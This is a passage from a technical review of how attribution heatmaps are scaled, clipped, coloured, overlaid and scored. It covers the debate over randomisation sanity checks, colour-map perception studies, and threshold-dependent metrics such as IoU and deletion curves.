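Tětková and colleagues drew one attribution map of a grain with four limits: the map's own maximum, the maximum over a set of maps, the map's own 99th percentile, and the 99th percentile over the set. They prefer the last because, in their view, scores from one method should be comparable across images, and a percentile is less sensitive to outliers than a maximum.

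De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, measured how much the source of the limits matters. Their method produces concept maps, which show where a network recognises a concept such as stripes. The user supplies example images of the concept, and the method weights the network's internal response grids by how closely each is associated with it. To scale a concept map M, they use a lower limit ℓ and an upper limit u that are the same for every image:

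$$\hat{M} = \frac{\min(\max(M, \ell),\, u) - \ell}{u - \ell}$$

The upper limit is computed from the example images and the lower limit from random images. Each limit is the median, across its set of images, of the maps' contraharmonic means. A map's contraharmonic mean is the sum of its squared values divided by the sum of its values, which gives high values extra weight without depending only on the highest. For the 1,000-pixel map, it is 60,400/2,350, or about 25.7, compared with an ordinary mean of 2.35 and a maximum of 100.

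They tested this on a network trained on images with planted tags, called T, C and Z, so they knew where each tag was. For each tag, they used 200 images with it and 200 without. The table shows how bright the maps were when the tag was absent, where 1 is full brightness, and how well they overlapped with the tag when it was present. The overlap measure is a version of IoU that needs no threshold. The table omits Z because the network did not reliably learn it.

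| Source of the limits | Tag absent: brightness, C | Tag absent: brightness, T | Tag present: overlap, C | Tag present: overlap, T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each map's own minimum and maximum | 0.4406 | 0.2668 | 0.3995 | 0.4139 |
| Shared, from contraharmonic means | 0.0028 | 0.0012 | 0.4252 | 0.4460 |
| Shared, from maxima | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.4601 | 0.4449 |
| Shared, from ordinary means | 0.0337 | 0.0169 | 0.2459 | 0.2743 |

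When the tag was present, scaling each map separately did almost as well as the best shared limits. When it was absent, separate scaling stretched the weak remaining response over the full range, making the average brightness more than 150 times as high as with the limits that De Santis and colleagues recommend. Printing only images that contain the concept would hide this problem from readers. The last row shows that shared limits can also be poor.

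Shared limits only help if the scores themselves are comparable. Attributions of a probability shrink as the model becomes more confident, so under a common limit a confident prediction can seem to have little evidence behind it.

Tětková and colleagues wanted to average maps from several methods whose scores differ in scale, so they transformed each map to follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, keeping the pixels in the same rank order. This puts the methods on one scale but also gives every map the same distribution of values, so a map with one sharp peak would have as many bright pixels as a map with gentle variation everywhere.

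### What clipping reveals and what it costs

Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues at Google (2019) examined the effect of clipping in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, an early study of how to draw attribution maps. For a photograph that a network labelled "fireboat", they computed Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, kept the positive scores, and scaled them so that the highest had a brightness of 255, the maximum on most screens.

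The picture showed water jets on the left of the boat but left out the jets on the right and the structure of the boat. It looked much like a picture of only the 500 highest-scoring pixels, which held 7.7% of the total attribution.

Attribution scores have a long tail, so a few very high scores can leave other pixels too dark to see. Sundararajan and colleagues ranked the pixels by score and found the one at which the running total reached 75% of the attribution. The maximum score was about 25 times that pixel's score, so its brightness was about 10 out of 255, which a viewer can't tell from black. Clipping the scores at the 99th percentile cut the ratio to 5 and raised the pixel's brightness to about 50, which is visible.

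The problem also occurred with other photographs and with methods other than Integrated Gradients. Across 63 images and three methods, a heatmap would have to show around 150,000 of a million pixels to cover 80% of the attribution.

Captum's default, which clips the top 2% of the total attribution, would barely change the fireboat picture. The top 500 pixels hold 7.7% of the attribution, so fewer than 130 pixels hold the top 2%. Clipping at the 99th percentile affects about 10,000 pixels in a million-pixel image.

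Clipping breaks the proportionality between attribution and brightness. Sundararajan and colleagues start from the principle that a feature with twice the attribution should look twice as bright. After clipping, the top 1% of pixels all look the same, so a viewer cannot tell which of them matters most.

Sundararajan and colleagues then asked five ophthalmologists which display better supported their assessment of diabetic retinopathy in retinal images. The first comparison was between a plain display and one in which the researchers had clipped the scores at the 95th percentile and set those below the 30th percentile to zero. It covered 87 images, each seen by two of the doctors.

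The doctors preferred the plain display to the clipped one by about two to one. The plain display more often missed important features, while the clipped one more often highlighted irrelevant ones. Sundararajan and colleagues conclude that their clipping was probably too aggressive and suggest giving viewers a slider. In a second comparison, with 51 images, the doctors preferred outlines around the important regions to the clipped display, again by about two to one.

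These results give little evidence about which display is more faithful to the model. The study recorded the doctors' preferences, not whether their diagnoses improved, and a feature that is irrelevant to a doctor may still affect the network's prediction. In one retinal image, the clipped display highlighted a notch that has nothing to do with the disease. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect the network had learned to associate certain cameras with certain diagnoses. A developer would want to see that notch, even if a doctor found it distracting.

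The study's description of its display transform is also ambiguous. The main text says that low scores were set to zero, but a figure caption says that they were raised to the 30th-percentile value.

### The dispute over randomised networks

In 2018, the treatment of signs was central to a dispute about whether attribution maps depend on what a model has learned. The dispute began with a workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018). *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* compared a network's maps before and after random weights replaced the learned ones, an early version of the randomisation test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

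One of their networks classified photographs, and the others classified MNIST digits, which are handwritten numerals on a black background. They reported that networks with random weights gave explanations that looked similar to those of trained networks and were also similar by rank correlation. They suggested that a network's architecture picks out low-level structure in an image even before training, and that this structure dominates the maps.

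In *A Note About*, a short reply, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) re-examined the result for Integrated Gradients on MNIST and traced the similarity to two choices in the analysis.

The first choice was the black baseline, which gives every black pixel a score of zero. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, so the same large set of pixels scores zero for any two networks. The second choice was to take absolute values, which puts those shared zeros at the bottom of both rankings.

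Together, these choices produce a high rank correlation between maps that have nothing else in common. Suppose a share q of the pixels is zero in both maps, while the other scores are positive and unrelated. Both maps then agree on every comparison between a zero pixel and a non-zero pixel. If tied pixels share their average rank, the rank correlation in a large map is

$$\rho = \frac{3q}{3q + (1-q)^2}$$

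This is 0 without shared zeros, 0.86 when half the pixels are zero, and 0.98 when 80% are. Sundararajan and Taly found the same pattern by simulation, with a correlation above 0.8 when half the positions were zero. They then recomputed the comparison for 50 digits:

| Scores compared | Rank correlation, trained and randomised network |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | near 1.0 |
| Absolute values, non-black pixels only | about 0.42 |
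| Signed values, all pixels | about 0 |

The middle row is nonzero because the factor x_i − x′_i does not depend on the weights. With a black baseline, this factor is the pixel's brightness, so brighter pixels tend to get larger absolute scores in both maps even when the slopes are effectively random. Sundararajan and Taly found an average correlation of 0.424 between random vectors multiplied by the same image. Keeping the signs removes the remaining agreement because positive and negative scores then fall on either side of the shared zeros, which move to the middle of both rankings.

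As Sundararajan and Taly randomised more layers, the sum of the attribution scores approached zero because the network no longer predicted the original label. Scaling every map to the full brightness range also hid this change. Printing the sum next to each map would have shown it.

Sundararajan and Taly examined one method on one dataset. They argued only that the workshop paper had failed to show that attribution methods are untrustworthy, not that the methods are trustworthy.

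Adebayo and colleagues responded in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which superseded the workshop paper. The new paper's signed rank correlations, described earlier, supported the reply's point about Integrated Gradients. It was also more specific about which methods failed the test. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals during the backward pass, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM.

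They maintained that Integrated Gradients pictures can still mislead. They had kept the signs, yet two other similarity measures remained high on photographs. One was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches. The other compares histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the direction of local edges.

They also trained networks on digits with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. The Integrated Gradients maps of these networks changed, particularly in sign, but the shape of the digit was still clearly visible. An analyst could have mistaken such a map for a legitimate explanation.

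Sundararajan and Taly were right that the rank correlation near 1.0 on MNIST came mostly from the shared zeros. But their correction doesn't solve the visual problem, because a viewer recognises the outline of a bird whether its edges are red or green. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, later confirmed that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map whatever the weights are. They also found that conclusions about images do not transfer directly to text.

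If two studies use Integrated Gradients on the same photograph, their heatmaps may look alike because both show that photograph, even if the studies' models rely on different parts of it.

### How researchers have revised the test

The randomisation test became a standard check for new attribution methods, but it has problems beyond the treatment of signs. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports that its results conflict with those of occlusion tests, which cover parts of an image to check whether the prediction changes as the map implies. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly in the randomisation test but clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients in the occlusion test.

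Part of the explanation is that the test rewards noise. SSIM compares patches A and B from two maps, and one of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance, and C₂ is a small constant. If a method returns random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the SSIM. The test counts low similarity as success, so pure noise gets nearly the best possible score. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy, which gives gradient methods an advantage that has nothing to do with how well they explain the model.

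Randomising only the upper layers also leaves the lower layers processing the image as before. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map must give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomisation. A faithful method's maps must therefore show some similarity before and after. When Binder and colleagues randomised the upper layers of an image network, the surface of a lake, skin and grss stayed irrelevant in the LRP maps, as they had been for the trained network.

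Binder and colleagues agree that a map should depend on the model's weights, but they object to using the test to rank methods or as the only reason to reject one. Sarpong and Commey add that a method can pass the test and still be useless for the task at hand.

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two repairs to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT averages over noisy copies of the input so that noise in the maps affects the result less. Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes, instead of comparing maps. The group first presented this second approach in a workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023).

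Neither has replaced the original. A review of evaluation methods, *Unifying VXAI* (2025), describes the comparison of maps before and after randomisation as the most common form and lists the noise-averaged version as a variation. Studies from 2026 still run the test in different ways:

- *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports rank correlation and HOG similarity but leaves out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues. Its rank correlation uses absolute values, the step that Sundararajan and Taly had criticised.
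- *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises only the last three fully connected layers of a network and treats the test as one diagnostic among several. The maps of one of its own methods, SplitLRP, hardly changed, with a rank correlation of about 1.00.
- *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather and climate models, compares the maps of the trained and randomised models with each other and also compares each of them with the input.

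The extra comparison in *GNN-VIEW* addresses the old dispute. If both maps resemble the input, that may be why they resemble each other.

The choice of similarity measure can still reverse the result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) presents a medical image classifier that produces its own map with each prediction. After randomisation, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was 0.963, which suggests that almost nothing had changed. But the rank correlation across image patches was negative, and the top 10% of patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

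If three patches score 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 in one map and 1.4, 1.2 and 1.0 in the other, the rank correlation is −1, but the cosine similarity is 0.964 (the sum of the products, 4.24, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths, 4.40). When all scores are positive and similar in size, cosine similarity is high whatever their order. *qZACH-ViT* therefore warns against relying on cosine similarity alone for smooth maps without negative values.

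### When the sign carries information

Yang and colleagues found that whether researchers should keep the sign depends on the method. In their benchmark, a planted trigger controls the network's prediction. They took images with the trigger and replaced the highest-scoring pixels, as many as the trigger covered, with those of the clean image. They then checked how often the network still gave the planted answer and how much of the trigger the map had highlighted. They ran these tests with both signed and absolute scores on three image datasets.

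Using the absolute values of the scores improved the results of all three gradient-based methods on every dataset. It made hardly any difference for Grad-CAM, even though Yang and colleagues had removed the step that sets negative values to zero. For Integrated Gradients and related methods, the effect varied between datasets, and absolute values helped less when the images were darker on average.

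Signed heatmaps from different methods are likely hard to compare because the sign's meaning depends on the method. A gradient's sign shows whether making a pixel brighter would raise or lower the output. Dark pixels that caused a prediction therefore get negative gradients, because brightening them lowers the output. In Integrated Gradients, a positive score means that the pixel's change from the baseline raised the output.

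Yang and colleagues therefore use absolute values for gradient-based methods and signed values for the others. This rule is sensible for locating important pixels, which their benchmark measures. The benchmark does not test whether a negative score correctly identifies evidence against a class. A researcher who wants to show such evidence needs the signs and a method that gives them a clear meaning.

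### Smoothing can make methods look alike

In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) tested whether blurring improves attribution maps. They arranged four photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid, computed an attribution map for the score of one class, and measured what share of the positive attribution fell in that class's photograph. A map that spread its attribution evenly would score 0.25.

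Without smoothing, Integrated Gradients did poorly at the pixel level. The maps were noisy, and positive scores were almost as common outside the correct photograph as inside it. Rao and colleagues then smoothed the maps with a Gaussian filter of width K, with σ set to K/4. On VGG19, the results improved as the filter got wider. With a 257-pixel filter on 448 by 448 images, Integrated Gradients did better than Grad-CAM did at the last convolutional layer, where Grad-CAM is usually applied.

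Smoothing helps because neighbouring positive and negative scores cancel out. Suppose four pixels in the correct photograph score 5, −4, 5 and −4, and four pixels in another photograph score −5, 4, −5 and 4. The positive scores total 10 in the first and 8 in the second, so the correct photograph gets 56% of the positive attribution. After averaging over the four pixels in each photograph, every pixel in the correct one scores 0.5 and every pixel in the other scores −0.5, so the correct photograph gets all of the positive attribution. If the researcher takes absolute values before averaging, every pixel scores 4.5 and the correct photograph's share is 50%. If a paper reports both steps but not their order, readers can't tell which calculation it used.

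Smoothing also made the maps more like those of Grad-CAM. Rao and colleagues scored both methods on how well they located the correct photograph in each grid. On VGG19, smoothing raised the rank correlation between the two methods' scores from 0.3 to 0.78, so they tended to do well and badly on the same grids. The correlation does not directly measure how similar the maps were pixel by pixel, but Rao and colleagues also found them highly consistent by eye.

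Some of this resemblance probably comes from the display. Enlarging Grad-CAM's coarse map by interpolation blurs it. A smoothing filter 257 pixels wide is wider than one of the photographs in the grid, so it removes most of the fine detail that distinguishes Integrated Gradients from Grad-CAM. If one study smooths its maps heavily and another does not, readers could mistake the filter's effect for a difference between the methods or the models.

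The effect also depends on the network. Rao and colleagues applied the same filter to input-times-gradient maps, which multiply each pixel by its gradient. The filter improved the maps for VGG19 but not for networks with batch normalisation, including a version of VGG19 with batch normalisation added. They attribute this to batch normalisation centring values around zero, which effectively randomises the signs of the individual contributions, so averaging no longer separates the evidence for a class from the evidence against it.

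## Colour maps, overlays and what viewers perceive

A colour map turns each pixel's scaled score, usually between 0 and 1, into a colour. *Visualizing Results*, part of the Zennit package's documentation, describes a colour map as a short list of colours at fixed positions. The software mixes neighbouring colours for the scores in between. Zennit's map "wred" has white at 0 and red at 1, so 0.5 becomes pink, an even mix of the two. Its map "bwr" has blue at 0, white at 0.5 and red at 1.

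In a sequential colour map, the colour gets steadily stronger from low to high. This suits scores where only the size matters, such as absolute values or Grad-CAM maps. A diverging map has a neutral midpoint and suits signed scores, as long as zero lands on that midpoint. Rainbow maps, a common choice for Grad-CAM, run through many hues, typically from blue through green and yellow to red. They have no neutral midpoint, and their colours don't get steadily stronger or lighter.

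### How zero turns blue

Zennit's documentation gives an example with scores from −0.5 to 1.0. Min-max scaling sends a score of zero to 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. Symmetric scaling instead finds the largest absolute value A and places each score s at

$$m = \frac{s + A}{2A}$$

so that zero always goes to 0.5. With the blue-white-red map, the two scalings give these colours:

| Score | Min-max position | Colour | Symmetric position | Colour |
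|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | full blue | 0.25 | half-strength blue |
| 0 | 0.33 | one-third-strength blue | 0.5 | white |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | white | 0.625 | quarter-strength red |
| 1.0 | 1 | full red | 1 | full red |

If scores range from −0.5 to 1.0, min-max scaling them onto a diverging blue-to-red colour map makes every score below 0.25 look blue, including the positive ones, so the figure wrongly appears mostly negative. The score of −0.5 also looks as strong as 1.0, though it has half the magnitude.

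Zennit's documentation recommends symmetric scaling when showing signed scores with a diverging colour map. However, the package defaults to min-max scaling and a diverging blue-white-red map, so a user who doesn't change these settings gets a misleading figure for signed scores.

With symmetric scaling, a sequential map such as white-to-red shows a score of zero as half-strength red, so an irrelevant background looks moderately important. Taking absolute values first doesn't fix the default settings, because min-max scaling then colours the least important pixels full blue, as if they were strong evidence against the class.

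### Rainbow maps and uneven steps

A colour map is perceptually uniform if equal steps in the numbers look like equal steps in colour. Lightness is a large part of this. The scale L\*, which runs from 0 for black to 100 for white, approximates how light a colour looks. Here is how it changes along jet, a widely used rainbow map:

| Position | Colour | L\* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | dark blue | 13 |
| 0.125 | blue | 32 |
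| 0.375 | cyan | 91 |
| 0.625 | yellow | 97 |
| 0.875 | red | 53 |
| 1 | dark red | 25 |

Lightness rises by 59 points between scores of 0.125 and 0.375, but by only 6 between 0.375 and 0.625. A viewer may therefore see a sharp edge where the scores change smoothly. In a greyscale printout, the highest score also looks darker than a score of 0.125.

Viridis, which runs from dark purple to yellow, avoids this because its lightness rises steadily. Cividis, a blue-to-yellow map designed with colour-blind viewers in mind, does too.

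The best-known experimental evidence against rainbow maps comes from a 2011 medical study by Borkin and colleagues, in which people looking for signs of heart disease in pictures of arteries made more mistakes with a rainbow map than with a perceptually more suitable one. However, in *Effect of color palettes in heatmaps perception*, Molina, Middel and Vázquez (2023) point to contradictory results in the literature, where a 1998 article rejected a palette that Reda and colleagues recommended in 2021. Reda and colleagues argue that colours people can easily name help them draw accurate conclusions, and a rainbow has many such colours.

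Both sides may be right about different tasks. Distinct hues help a viewer match one cell to a legend, but lightness that rises and falls obscures the overall shape of the map. Viridis combines several hues with a steady rise in lightness. In their own experiment, Molina and colleagues showed 85 people grids of 900 coloured cells, described as counts of bicycles, and asked for the value of a circled cell. Estimates were more accurate with viridis than with Blues, a sequential map from near-white to dark blue. The two maps did not differ significantly when people had to find a cell with a given value.

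People also tended to guess too low with the Blues palette and too high with viridis. If two papers showed identical scores in these palettes, their readers would tend to err in opposite directions.

Captum's default map for signed scores runs from red through white to green, and the most common forms of colour blindness make red and green hard to tell apart. The two colours are also close in lightness, with an L\* of 53 for the red and 46 for the green. A colour-blind reader can see that a pixel matters but may not be able to tell whether it counts for or against the prediction.

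Captum's colours for words also make a negative word look much darker on a white page than an equally important positive one. The code specifies a lightness of 60% for a score of −1 and 50% for a score of +1, but it uses a colour system whose "lightness" doesn't match what people see. On the L\* scale, which approximates perceived lightness, the red for −1 is about 55 and the green for +1 is about 78.

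### The same colour in different packages

The meaning of each colour also varies between packages. The Grad-CAM code in AiTLAS, a toolbox for satellite images, builds on the popular package pytorch-grad-cam and uses the jet colour map by default. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmaction.utils.gradcam_utils*, which applies Grad-CAM to video models, uses viridis.

| Package and setting | Highest score | Zero | Lowest negative score |
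|---|---|---|---|
| Captum, absolute values (default) | dark blue | near-white | dark blue if equally large |
| Captum, signed | green | white | red |
| Zennit, default | red | depends on the limits | blue |
| AiTLAS, Grad-CAM | dark red | dark blue | removed before colouring |
| OpenMMLab, Grad-CAM | yellow | dark purple | removed before colouring |

In default figures, strong blue marks the most important pixels in Captum, the lowest scores in Zennit, and pixels with no positive evidence in AiTLAS. Red marks evidence against the prediction in signed Captum figures and evidence for it in Zennit figures.

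A coding slip can even reverse the heatmap colours within one package. Image software stores colour channels in either red-green-blue or blue-green-red order, and AiTLAS defaults to blue-green-red unless the user sets an option. If someone supplies a red-green-blue photograph without setting it, red and blue swap in the heatmap, and the highest scores appear blue. The photograph itself still looks normal, so readers can't tell from it that the heatmap colours are swapped.

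### What the photograph does to the colours

Researchers often lay a heatmap over the photograph so that viewers can see which objects it highlights. For each pixel, the software mixes the heatmap colour h with the photograph's colour p, giving the photograph a weight w:

$$c = (1 - w)\,h + w\,p$$

AiTLAS sets the overlay weight w to 0.5 by default, which averages the heatmap's colour with the image's at each pixel. With colours written as red, green and blue values from 0 to 1, the jet colour map shows a score of 0.875 as pure red, (1, 0, 0). Over a pure green pixel, (0, 1, 0), this gives a dark olive, (0.5, 0.5, 0). A score of 0.625 is yellow, (1, 1, 0), and gives the same olive over a black pixel, (0, 0, 0), so a reader can't tell the two scores apart from the colour alone.

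AiTLAS then divides the mixed picture by its largest value. Suppose the heatmap has a pure red pixel over an entirely black photograph. The largest value in the mix is 0.5, so the division restores the red to full brightness. If one corner of the photograph is white, the largest value is at least 0.75, and the same red pixel is at least a third darker. The colour of a pixel therefore depends on its score, on the photograph underneath it, and on how bright the rest of the photograph is.

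Captum turns the photograph grey before mixing it with the heatmap, which prevents clashes in hue but not in lightness. With Captum's default blues and equal mixing, a score of zero over a black pixel gives a medium grey, while the highest score over a white pixel gives a lighter greyish blue. A viewer who takes darker to mean more important will rank these two pixels in the wrong order.

Another Captum option multiplies the photograph by the scores, so areas with low scores go dark. A black pixel stays black however high its score. Readers may then conclude that dark objects had no effect on the model's output, even when the attribution method gave them high scores.

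### Why readers can't recover the numbers

If a heatmap has no photograph underneath and the reader knows the colour map, they can match each colour to a position between 0 and 1. To convert that position to a score, they also need the limits of the scale. A position of 0.8 means a score of 0.008 if the limits were 0 and 0.01, and a score of 80 if they were 0 and 100. A colour bar labelled with the original scores shows these limits.

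Captum leaves out the colour bar by default. Switching it on shows readers which colours represent high scores, but they still can't compare the sizes of scores in two figures, because Captum rescales the scores before drawing them. The bar's labels run from 0 to 1, or from −1 to 1 for signed scores, whatever the original values were.

Some image files keep information about a heatmap that is lost in print. Zennit saves a single-channel heatmap as a whole number from 0 to 255 for each pixel, with a separate list of colours. Anyone with the original file can change the colour map, using a script included with Zennit, and can read the scaled scores to within rounding error. To recover the original scores, they also need the limits used for scaling. They can no longer do any of this reliably from an image in which the heatmap has been laid over a photograph.

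### What viewers make of the same scores

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, tested whether the type of display changes people's judgement of a map. They used Grad-CAM maps that only partly matched the object in a photograph, because they expected the display to matter little when the match was obvious. Ninety participants, most with little or no background in AI, each judged 60 maps. A third of the participants saw heatmaps, a third saw contour lines and a third saw masks, which show only whether each pixel is above a threshold. For each map, they saw nine versions with different value limits or thresholds and picked those they thought captured the object faithfully.

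People accepted more versions as the overlap between map and object grew, but the size of the increase depended on the display. In Zhao and colleagues' statistical model, an extra 0.1 of overlap (IoU) added about 0.8 accepted versions for heatmaps and 0.9 for contours, but only 0.4 for masks. When a map covered the object and spilled over its edges, people accepted an average of 3.9 heatmaps, 4.2 contour displays and 2.6 masks. This is probably because viewers can discount weakly coloured spillover in a heatmap, whereas a mask shows the whole highlighted area equally strongly.

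The study measured whether people thought a map matched an object, not whether the map was faithful to the model. It used one colour scale throughout, so it provides evidence about the type of display and the limits but not about the choice of palette.

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) gave the words in 150 review sentences random scores, coloured them in shades of red, and asked 50 people to rate from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. Since the scores were random, any systematic effect of the words themselves had to come from the readers.

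The shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. But ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell. Schuff and colleagues suspect that the initial rise occurs because longer words have a larger coloured area. Word length also affected ratings in a 25-person German study and in a third, 60-person study that used Integrated Gradients scores instead of random ones. A word's position in the sentence had a significant effect only in the German study.

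People also judged shades relative to each other. In both English studies, a word's rating depended on how its score ranked within the sentence as well as on the shade itself. One participant gave "Best" a 2 because its pink was paler than the other words' shades. This makes comparing papers harder, because the same shade may look more or less important depending on what surrounds it. Replacing the colours with bar charts removed the effect of word length but not the effect of rank.

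Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, confirmed the effect of word length with 100 people and sentences from Wikipedia, then examined adjacent words. With random scores, the word to the left could shift a word's rating towards its own importance if both belonged to the same phrase, so a strongly coloured "New" could make "York" seem more important. Unrelated neighbours had the opposite effect. With SHAP scores, neighbours still influenced the ratings, but in a different pattern. Adding up the scores of a phrase before colouring it might reduce this problem, but it would change the input features that the map describes.

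### Experiments that change only the colours

There is little direct evidence on colour maps for attribution. In the closest experiment, *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) showed 455 people heatmaps from LRP, Grad-CAM or LIME in three colour maps: blue-white-red, coolwarm (a softer blue-to-red map) and cividis. Participants judged from each heatmap whether the model's prediction was correct.

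Participants were right 51.4% of the time, close to guessing. Labarta and colleagues report no significant differences in performance between the colour maps, but their published tests compare people with and without visual impairments within each map, not one map with another. And if people can hardly do the task at all, the study is unlikely to detect any benefit from a better colour map.

The colours did seem to affect how the task felt. The 78 participants with visual impairments, 55 of them colour-blind, reported less confidence than the others, and the gap was wider with cividis than with blue-white-red. This is surprising because cividis is intended to help colour-blind viewers. The type of map may explain this, since cividis is sequential and the other two maps are diverging, so the experiment changed more than the palette. The experiment didn't include a rainbow map.

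Other user studies change too much at once to isolate the effect of colour. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared three attribution methods with 166 people and found that Grad-CAM helped them most in predicting a classifier's performance. But Grad-CAM's maps used warm and cold colours, while LIME's cut out whole regions and Guided Backpropagation's traced edges, so some of Grad-CAM's advantage may come from how its results were displayed.

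*Affective Color Scales for Colormap Data Visualizations* (2025), a study of the emotional associations of colours in ordinary data maps, used a cleaner design. It first selected 16 maps with similar associations in greyscale, then applied 16 colour scales to them. Interpretability researchers could do the same with attribution scores and ask viewers which parts of the input mattered most.

### Does colour matter if the scores are public?

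Colour does not hinder re-analysis when researchers publish the arrays of scores behind their figures, because anyone can then redraw the figures.

Published arrays don't help people who judge heatmaps by eye, such as a doctor looking at a marked scan or a researcher skimming a paper, because they may never open the arrays. Even an accurate array would not have stopped Schuff and colleagues' participants from giving longer words higher ratings.

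It is less clear how much these misreadings matter in practice. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a systematic review of user studies with attribution maps, found that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results, while explanation-related factors had "surprisingly little impact". A poor palette may therefore matter little when someone is deciding whether to accept a model's answer. Comparing two published heatmaps is a different task, because the colours are often the only evidence the reader has, and the same scores can produce a blue background in one figure and a white one in the other.

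## Thresholds and metrics used to score maps

Benchmarks of attribution methods can produce tens of thousands of maps, too many to judge by eye, and viewers' judgements depend partly on the type of display. Researchers therefore often compute a score from each map's numerical values and compare the averages. Colour doesn't affect these scores, but researchers still have to decide what a good map should match, which formula to use and, for many formulas, what threshold to apply to the map's values.

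Some scores measure how closely the map matches an annotation, such as a mask marking the object's pixels. Others measure how the model's output changes when researchers alter the pixels that the map ranks highest.

### Comparing a map with a mask

Write A_i for a map's value at pixel i, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and let G_i be 1 inside the mask and 0 outside it. A threshold τ turns the map into a set S_τ of selected pixels, those with A_i ≥ τ. The overlap with the mask G is then

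$$\mathrm{IoU}(\tau) = \frac{|S_\tau \cap G|}{|S_\tau \cup G|}$$

The pointing game looks only at the highest pixel and counts a hit if it lies inside the mask. A method's score is its share of hits over all images. The energy-based pointing game measures what share of the attribution lies inside the mask:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_i A_i G_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

A metric is "hard" if it uses only the selected set and "soft" if it uses the values themselves. IoU also has a soft form, which divides the sum of min(A_i, G_i) by the sum of max(A_i, G_i).

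Here are two invented maps of the same image, with the object's four cells in bold:

| Map A | | | | Map B | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.1 | **1.0** | **0.4** | 0.1 | 0.4 | **0.8** | **0.8** | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | **0.4** | **0.4** | 0.1 | 0.4 | **0.8** | **0.8** | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.5, map A selects one cell of the object, so its IoU is 1/4. Map B selects the whole object and one cell beside it, so its IoU is 4/5. At a threshold of 0.3, map A selects exactly the object and its IoU rises to 1, while map B selects twelve cells and its IoU falls to 4/12.

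| Score | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| IoU, threshold 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| IoU, threshold 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| IoU, four highest cells | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Soft IoU | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Pointing game | hit | miss |
| Share inside the mask | 0.73 | 0.46 |

Map B would score higher in a paper that used a threshold of 0.5, and map A in one that used 0.3. Studies do use different thresholds. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025), which explains classifiers of radar images, cuts its maps at 45% of the maximum. It also tests three thresholds on several images and finds that the best one varies by image. *Winsor-CAM* (2025) uses Otsu's method, which finds the cut that best separates bright from dark pixels in each map. It argues that a fixed cut of 0.5 assumes a distribution of values that may not hold. The adaptive cut avoids that assumption, but two IoU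 scores in the same table may then come from quite different thresholds.

*Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) avoids picking a single threshold by computing the IoU at 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and taking the area under the resulting curve. For the two grids, the areas are nearly equal, 0.456 for map A and 0.445 for map B, even though map A matches the object perfectly at some thresholds and map B never does. The area still depends on the scaling, because one extreme pixel can push nearly all the others below every threshold.

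### Insertion and deletion curves

A mask shows where the object is, but the model may be using something else. Deletion curves test the map against the model instead. The researcher replaces the highest-scoring pixels in n steps and records the probability p_k of the class after each step k, starting from p_0 for the intact image. The score is the area under the curve:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}$$

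Suppose the probability starts at 0.9. If removing pixels in one map's order lowers it to 0.3, 0.1 and 0 in three steps, the area under the curve is 0.28. If another map's order gives 0.8, 0.4 and 0, the area is 0.55. The smaller area is better because the pixels that the map ranked highest mattered most. Insertion adds pixels instead of removing them, so a larger area is better.

The choice of replacement for deleted pixels can change which method scores best. Take a linear model with weights 3 and 1 and inputs 1 and 5. Setting the first input to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 5, so the best map ranks the second input higher. If deletion instead reduces an input by 1, the output falls by 3 for the first input and 1 for the second, so the best map ranks the first higher. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves more generally that if deletion adds a perturbation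 to the pixels of a linear model, plain gradients and SmoothGrad give the best possible order.

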